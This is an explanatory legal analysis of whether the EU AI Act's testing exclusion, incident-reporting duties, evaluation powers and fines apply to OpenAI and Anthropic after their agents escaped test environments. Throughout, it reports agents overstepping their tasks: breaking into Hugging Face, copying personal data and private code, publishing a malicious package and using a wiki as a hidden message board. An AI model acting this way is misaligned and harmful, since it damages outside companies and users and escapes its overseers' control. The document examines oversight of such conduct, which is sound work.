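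The companies have a good answer, however, because the guidelines only describe how the Commission intends to apply the law. They do not bind the courts, and they cannot narrow an exclusion that legislators wrote into the Act. Article 2(8) excludes pre-market testing from the whole regulation, including Article 55. "Development" can also sensibly be read in a way that fits the exclusion. On that reading, a company must consider risks arising from how it developed a model, such as training that rewarded cheating, only if it sells the model.

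According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The alleged breach would then be the company's poor preparation, not the attack itself, so the Commission would not have to argue that the company had put an escaped agent into service. But it would be objecting to how the company conducted internal research, which Article 2(8) protects if the model is not yet on the market.

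### The Commission official's position

The official, speaking anonymously, told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." The official added that the Act "becomes enforceable" if a model escapes and then affects the EU market, and gave Hugging Face as an example. According to Euronews, as relayed by Bot Mutiny, the Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

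The comparison explains why the Commission wants to act but gives it no legal basis. Article 2(8) mentions neither escapes nor effects on the market. The best argument for the official's position is that the article excludes only the activities of research, testing and development. Breaking into Hugging Face was not one of these merely because it began during a test, so the exclusion arguably ends where the agent leaves the test environment.

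Even if a court accepted this, the Commission would have to show that the company had duties under Article 55 for the model concerned. The official may have mentioned market impact to try to show this. The Act's definition of systemic risk refers to a significant impact on the EU market, so the official may have been describing when an escape becomes a systemic risk that the provider should have mitigated.

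The promise not to enforce during testing is partly a policy choice. Article 2(8) covers only the period before a model goes on the market, so it does not protect tests of a model already on sale. The Commission's broad interpretation could lead to its first legal clashes with the companies, according to Punto Informatico.

### Contained tests, unreleased models and models on sale

The two sides agree that the exclusion covers a test of an unreleased model that stays inside its test environment, and the Commission does not intend to enforce the Act in that case. If the model is already on sale, the exclusion does not apply, but a contained test is unlikely to cause legal trouble because Article 55 requires companies to evaluate their models. The AI Office could still ask for the documentation.

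Scannell's argument is strongest when the escaped model is unreleased, the hardest case, because the company has neither sold the model nor put it into service. The Commission can rely on the word "development" and on its view that an attack on an outsider is no longer a test. Recital 97 may also help the Commission, because it exempts models used for purely internal processes only if they are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. An agent that copies strangers' personal data arguably affects their rights. However, a recital can help interpret the articles but cannot create a duty they lack.

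The answer may also depend on whether the model is separate from the company's products. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that the Commission's guidelines count everything a provider builds from one large pre-training run as the same model, even work done before release. An internal version built from the same run as a commercial model would therefore count as that commercial model. The text of the Act favours a company that trained its internal model from scratch and never sold it. The Commission has a much better case if the internal model shares a pre-training run with a commercial one, provided the courts accept its guidelines.

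The AI Office's powers over unreleased models are also uncertain. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the office can restrict or recall dangerous models "placed on the EU market", but a recall would achieve little against an unreleased model. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, warns that providers can say they have shut a model down and switched to another. OpenAI did stop all use of its research model in July.

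When a model already on sale escapes, the provider's duties clearly apply, because the exclusion for pre-market testing does not cover it. The provider could object that the tested version, with reduced refusals and no filters, was not the product its customers use. This objection would probably fail, because the guidelines treat a provider's later changes as part of the same model. The dispute would then be about whether the provider had assessed and mitigated the risks well enough.

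The known incidents cover both kinds of escape:

| Model | Status, as far as known | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Available in Europe by the end of July 2026 | Escape by a model on sale |
| OpenAI's research model | Never intended for release | Escape by an unreleased model |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5 | Commercial models, but it is unclear whether they were on sale during the tests | Either |
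| Anthropic's research model | Internal | Escape by an unreleased model |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Probably not yet released | Escape by an unreleased model |

The case for applying the Act to OpenAI is strongest for GPT-5.6 Sol. *After an AI broke into Hugging Face*, by the Digital SME Alliance, a European association of small technology companies, stresses that this model is a released product with duties attached, not an experiment. But outside investigators estimate that the research model ran about 95 percent of the agents in the attack, so the strongest case concerns the model with the smaller role, unless the two share a pre-training run. OpenAI has said only that they are similar in size.

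Anthropic's legal position depends mainly on when each test took place, when the model went on sale in the EU, and which models share a pre-training run. Anthropic could easily provide these facts in its reply to the AI Office. Without them, an outsider cannot say whether Anthropic's position is better or worse than OpenAI's.

### Whether the breaches were serious incidents

Article 55 also requires providers to report serious incidents. The Act counts an incident or malfunction as serious only if it leads to one of the four kinds of harm listed in Article 3. It can lead to that harm "directly or indirectly", as Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 73 serious incident reporting deployer guide* notes.

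The agents' behaviour easily counts as a malfunction. The Commission's draft guidance on high-risk AI systems, which uses the same definition, lists unexpected behaviour as an example, according to Hunton's *European Commission opens consultation on EU AI Act serious incident guidance*. Harm is harder to establish, because none of the break-ins is known to have injured anyone or disrupted critical infrastructure. The remaining possibilities are harm to fundamental rights and harm to property.

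Protection of personal data is a fundamental right in the EU, and Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded the email address of every user of one service and copied chat histories. But A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that, under the same draft guidance, a provider must report only infringements that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale. A database with several hundred rows would probably not meet that threshold, even if all its users lived in the EU. The guidance does not govern general-purpose models directly, so the AI Office could set a lower threshold for them.

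For Hugging Face, serious harm to property is the more plausible ground for applying the Act. The company had to rebuild compromised machines and replace credentials, and the agents copied private source code. Hugging Face has not published the cost, and it is unclear whether "property" includes data and the proper working of a server.

In practice, the reporting rules go beyond this definition, because the Commission also expects providers to report serious cybersecurity breaches and the Code of Practice sets deadlines for doing so. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The attack was probably reportable if the Commission's wider reading holds, but it is doubtful that the Act's definition alone covers it.

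OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, so a formal charge of failing to report it looks unlikely. Filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing under the Commission's reporting template, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* points out. It is unclear whether Anthropic, which briefed officials, also filed a formal report on any of its four incidents.

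OpenAI's treatment of less serious cases shows how uncertain the duty to report is. In May, its agents used RubyGems, a public software registry, and a Commission spokesperson confirmed in September that the company had filed no formal report about it. Independent researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw there. OpenAI said the agents had performed harmless tasks and retrieved public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted exploitation. Soares says the Act required a report, but Euractiv notes that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it.

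Euractiv suggested that OpenAI might be interpreting the duty narrowly, partly because it had also not reported a case in which its agents used a German-language wiki as a message board. But The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says that a Commission spokesperson later confirmed receiving a report on the wiki, though he would not say when it had arrived. Euractiv was probably relying on information from early September, before OpenAI filed the report. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the agents' 18,000 wiki posts do not clearly fit the Code's categories of security breaches or serious harm. OpenAI's decision to report them suggests that it reads the duty more broadly than Euractiv thought, or that it became more cautious after being criticised.

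### Effects in the EU

The Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, so it can apply to American companies. Most of its duties do not depend on where a hacking victim is located. The location matters here because Article 55(1)(b) concerns systemic risks at EU level, and because the Commission official said that enforcement would require an impact on the EU market.

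French founders started Hugging Face in New York, and the company has an office in Paris. The Commission's case need not depend on which Hugging Face office or legal entity ran the affected servers, because developers in the EU use the platform. According to Bot Mutiny, Euronews reported that the attack affected customers in the EU.

How the attack affected Hugging Face's customers is unclear. The customer datasets that the agents opened seemed to contain material related to the tests, and Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models. If the agents copied a customer's data, that would be much stronger evidence of an effect than a customer changing a password after reading about the attack.

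The Act may not require a large actual effect, though, because its definition of systemic risk includes reasonably foreseeable negative effects that can spread at scale. The agents had administrator-level access to parts of a platform from which companies across Europe download models, so the Commission could argue that harm to European users was foreseeable. The fact that Hugging Face stopped the attack in time would not by itself defeat this argument, which depends on what OpenAI should have anticipated.

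Anthropic's incidents give the Commission less evidence of a risk at EU level. Anthropic has not said where the organisations were, and breaking into one small company in the EU would not by itself create such a risk. The malicious package on PyPI is the best example of a risk that could spread, since programmers around the world install software from PyPI. But the package was online only briefly, and few systems ran it.

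A provider's duties do not extend to models that the Act otherwise excludes, even when the agents took data from people in the EU. *Article 2*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists "affected persons that are located in the Union" among those to whom the Act applies, but this only brings those people within the Act's scope.

### July events and August powers

The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, 20 days before the Commission gained the power to investigate or fine model providers. But providers' duties had applied since August 2025, so OpenAI cannot argue that the rules did not yet apply, except for a model covered by the transition period that runs until August 2027.

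The AI Office can almost certainly ask about the July incidents. EU courts generally apply new procedural rules to earlier events, and past incidents are relevant to whether a company complies with the Act today. A company that left a weakness in place after 2 August would be in breach when the AI Office already had its powers.

Fines for conduct that ended in July would be easier to challenge in court. Article 101, which allows the Commission to fine providers of general-purpose models, did not apply until 2 August 2026 under Article 113. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids a heavier penalty than the one that applied when the offence took place, and in July the Act provided for no such fine. The Commission could reply that the duties were already in force and that companies had known the date of the penalties since 2024, but this advance notice did not make the penalties apply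 any earlier.

A similar problem arose when two EU countries began examining possible breaches of the Act's bans in April 2025. *Two EU countries probe AI Act's bans, but legal challenges loom* (Bertuzzi, 2025) warned that fines could face legal challenges if authorities issued them before the enforcement chapter took effect. The AI Office avoided part of this problem by sending its formal requests only after its powers began, but it still has to deal with conduct from before 2 August.

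The Commission could reduce the risk by concentrating on what the companies did or failed to do after 2 August. It could examine whether OpenAI updated its risk assessments for GPT-5.6 Sol and secured its other test environments. Pandit suggests checking whether companies keep their commitments under the Code of Practice, which include reassessing risks after serious incidents. Anthropic's fourth incident may be its easiest to pursue on timing, even though it is the oldest, because Anthropic found the January attack in August. Any duty to report it therefore arose around or after the time the AI Office's powers began. The Commission would still have to show that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 fell under the Act and that the attack was serious enough to report.

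## The companies' replies and the possible formal investigations

By early December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both replied to the AI Office. According to Stanciuc, a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission was "currently assessing the replies received from both OpenAI and Anthropic" and had so far only sent requests for information. Bloomberg reported in the same article, published on 4 December, that formal proceedings against both companies could open that month.

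Public reports do not describe the companies' replies or give their dates. Neither company immediately answered Bloomberg's requests for comment. By replying to the AI Office, the companies avoided the simplest breach of Article 91, which is to ignore a request, but the Office still has to judge whether the answers are complete and correct.

That may take time, because both companies were still disclosing more incidents in the autumn. A reply that was accurate when sent could have needed a correction a few weeks later.

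### Bloomberg's report of 4 December

Bloomberg cited unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said the decision could also be delayed until January. Other outlets soon carried the story but did not independently confirm it. *Bloomberg* (2026), on the Greek news site Newpost, credits Reuters, which was passing on Bloomberg's report. A Russian version, Век's *Еврокомиссия готовит расследования против OpenAI и Anthropic из-за взломов ИИ-агентов летом* (2026), also relies on Bloomberg.

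The retellings differ in how firm the plan sounds. Newpost writes that the Commission plans to start proceedings as early as December and does not mention January. Stanciuc and Век write that the start could be delayed until January, which suggests that the Commission had not made a final decision.

The spokesperson neither confirmed nor contradicted the report. Officials can assess replies and prepare an investigation at the same time, and the Commission would be unlikely to announce proceedings before deciding to open them. Bloomberg's sources also described the questions to the companies much as the Commission had in its November statement on the Scientific Panel. This makes the sources somewhat more credible, though they could have taken their description from that statement.

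Relations with the United States could affect the timing of the AI Office's decision on formal investigations. Век reported, citing Bloomberg, that investigations might increase tensions with Washington because President Donald Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies. Trump had already threatened "substantial" tariffs after the EU fined Google $1 billion in July under the Digital Markets Act, its competition law for large online platforms, The Next Web reported. No source says that this pressure has delayed the decision.

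### What a risk-assessment case would examine

Bloomberg's sources suggested the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment. In that case, the most important evidence would be what each company knew and wrote down before its agents broke in.

If the Commission investigated OpenAI, it would probably start with the weeks before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI restarted the tests two days after discovering that agents had taken control of an internal service. The Commission could ask whether anyone updated the risk assessment before the restart, and whether the assessment covered the possibility that agents might attack an outside company. OpenAI's statement that the early signals "should have" led to a faster response would help the Commission, although an admission made with hindsight does not prove that the company broke the law.

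Anthropic had fewer warnings, so a case against it would probably focus on the open internet connection, which neither the company nor its testing partner knew about. The Commission could argue that an adequate assessment would have included checking the connection before each test, as Anthropic now requires. Anthropic could reply that it had reasonably relied on a specialist firm, but this defence would be weak if the model's provider has the duty to assess the risk.

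In both cases, the Commission would still face the objections about exempt research and about conduct from before 2 August.

### Further questions

The AI Office's least intrusive option is to send more requests under Article 91, which it can do without opening formal proceedings. It could ask for documents that the first replies mentioned but did not include, such as a risk assessment or the records of an alert.

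The office can also check what the companies tell it. Officials may question company staff, according to the legal news site JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026), and employees and users can report suspected violations through confidential channels. Mätzler lists a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a separate channel for companies that build products on someone else's model. Employees may be especially useful sources because outsiders cannot see who read an internal warning or why a test continued.

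### Evaluating a model under Article 92

Article 92 allows the AI Office to test a model itself. Under the version of the Act adopted in 2024, it can do so if the information it obtained under Article 91 is not enough to assess whether the provider complies, or if it wants to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after a qualified alert from the Scientific Panel. Insufficient replies to the formal requests would meet the first condition. Euronews reported that the AI Office had found the companies' earlier documents insufficient, but those would not meet it because the companies had provided them voluntarily.

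The Commission can ask for access to the model through its API or other technical means, including source code. It may also appoint independent experts, including members of the Scientific Panel, to carry out the evaluation. Mätzler writes that the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support this kind of testing.

Before August, the EU needed the companies' agreement to get access to their models. Anthropic, for example, gave the EU access to Mythos only in June, after months of requests from officials, according to The Next Web. The Commission can now fine a provider that does not give access for an evaluation.

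The AI Office must consult the AI Board, made up of representatives of the EU's member states, before it starts an evaluation. The Board discussed AI incidents on 18 November, but the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) does not name any company or mention an evaluation. The next meeting is due in early March, though an evaluation could start sooner if the AI Office consults the members outside a meeting.

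An evaluation would answer only some of the questions about the incidents. Testers could measure how readily GPT-5.6 Sol attacks systems outside its task, or repeat Anthropic's experiments on Mythos 5 without relying on the company. They could learn less about the model that ran most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI stopped using it in July. Testing the models would not show why Anthropic's test machines had an open connection or why OpenAI's responders failed to pass on a warning.

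Another provision of Article 92 suits those questions better. Before requesting access to a model, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal testing, safeguards and other procedures. The office could therefore examine how the companies run their tests without evaluating a model.

### Required changes and market restrictions under Article 93

Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to change something. The 2024 text lists three kinds of measure:

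- steps to comply with Article 53, on the general duties of model providers, or Article 54, on authorised representatives in the EU;
- measures to reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it;
- restricting the model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it.

The first item does not mention Article 55, the provision most relevant to the incidents. To order OpenAI or Anthropic to contain their tests better, the Commission would probably have to use the second item, which requires it to evaluate a model first. The third and harshest kind of measure does not have this condition and only has to be "necessary and appropriate". In practice, a court would be unlikely to accept a market ban imposed without strong technical evidence.

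Benzinga's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face New EU AI Crackdown as Regulators Gain Enforcement Power* (2026), which relays a CNBC report, says that regulators can limit the availability of systems they consider a significant risk. This power received much of the attention when enforcement began, but it would be a poor remedy for these incidents. A restriction would take a product away from European customers, while the failures happened inside the companies' own tests, and a company could go on testing the restricted model outside the EU.

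A negotiated outcome is more likely. If a provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Both companies have already announced changes that could be the basis for such commitments, including real-time monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. Making these measures binding would mainly prevent the companies from dropping them without the Commission's consent.

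### Grounds for a fine under Article 101

The Commission does not have to evaluate a model or order changes before it imposes a fine. Under Article 101, it can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules for general-purpose models. The copy in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* also lists three failures to cooperate:

- not complying with a request for information, or giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers;
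- not carrying out a measure requested under Article 93;
- not giving the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

Each of these is a separate ground for a fine. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, made the same point to The Next Web when the powers took effect. A company could therefore comply with all its safety duties and still be fined for a misleading answer about them.

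A fine for a false or incomplete answer would be easier for the AI Office to defend than one for the break-ins. The companies replied after 2 August, so the Commission would not be punishing conduct from before its powers began. It would also not have to show that an escaped test agent falls under the Act, though a company might argue that the AI Office had no right to ask about exempt research. No public source suggests that either company gave a false or incomplete answer.

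A company could be held liable for an honest mistake in its reply if it was negligent. Anthropic's hurried first review missed an attack. If a provider based a formal reply on a similar review without disclosing its limits, the Commission could argue that the provider had been negligent. A provider that explains those limits and promptly corrects its answer should be in a much better position.

The Commission must send a provider preliminary findings and give it a chance to respond before imposing a fine. The provider can then challenge the fine at the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. Opening formal proceedings in December or January would therefore be an early step. The Commission opened its first proceedings under the Digital Services Act, against the social network X, in December 2023 and took two years to impose a fine.

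### How large a fine could be

The maximum fine is 3 percent of the provider's total worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The 3 percent figure is the higher one for any provider with turnover above €500 million.

| Worldwide annual turnover | 3 percent of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
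| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €1 billion | €30 million | €30 million |
| €10 billion | €300 million | €300 million |
| €50 billion | €1.5 billion | €1.5 billion |

The turnover figures in the table are examples, not estimates for either company. OpenAI and Anthropic each have an annual turnover well over €500 million, so the percentage would apply to both. Each extra €1 billion in turnover raises the maximum fine by €30 million.

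AI companies often announce annualised revenue, which is a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve. If sales are growing quickly, this figure is higher than the turnover of the last full financial year, and 3 percent of it would overstate the maximum fine.

The maximum fine could also depend on when the Commission makes its decision. EU competition law uses similar wording, and under it, courts normally use turnover from the last full business year before the Commission imposes the fine, not the year before the breach. If the same rule applies here, the maximum for a fine imposed in 2027 would depend on 2026 turnover, and a long investigation would raise it for a company whose turnover is still growing.

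The Commission often fines companies far less than the maximum, however. In July, it fined Google $1 billion under the Digital Markets Act, which allows fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of roughly $400 billion in 2025, so the maximum was about $40 billion, or 40 times the actual fine.

Under Article 101, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, as well as any commitments the provider has made under Article 93 or the Code of Practice. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the Code and made changes after the incidents, which should count in their favour. The scale of the Hugging Face attack and the warnings before it would count against OpenAI, and the months in which Anthropic failed to notice its incidents would count against Anthropic.
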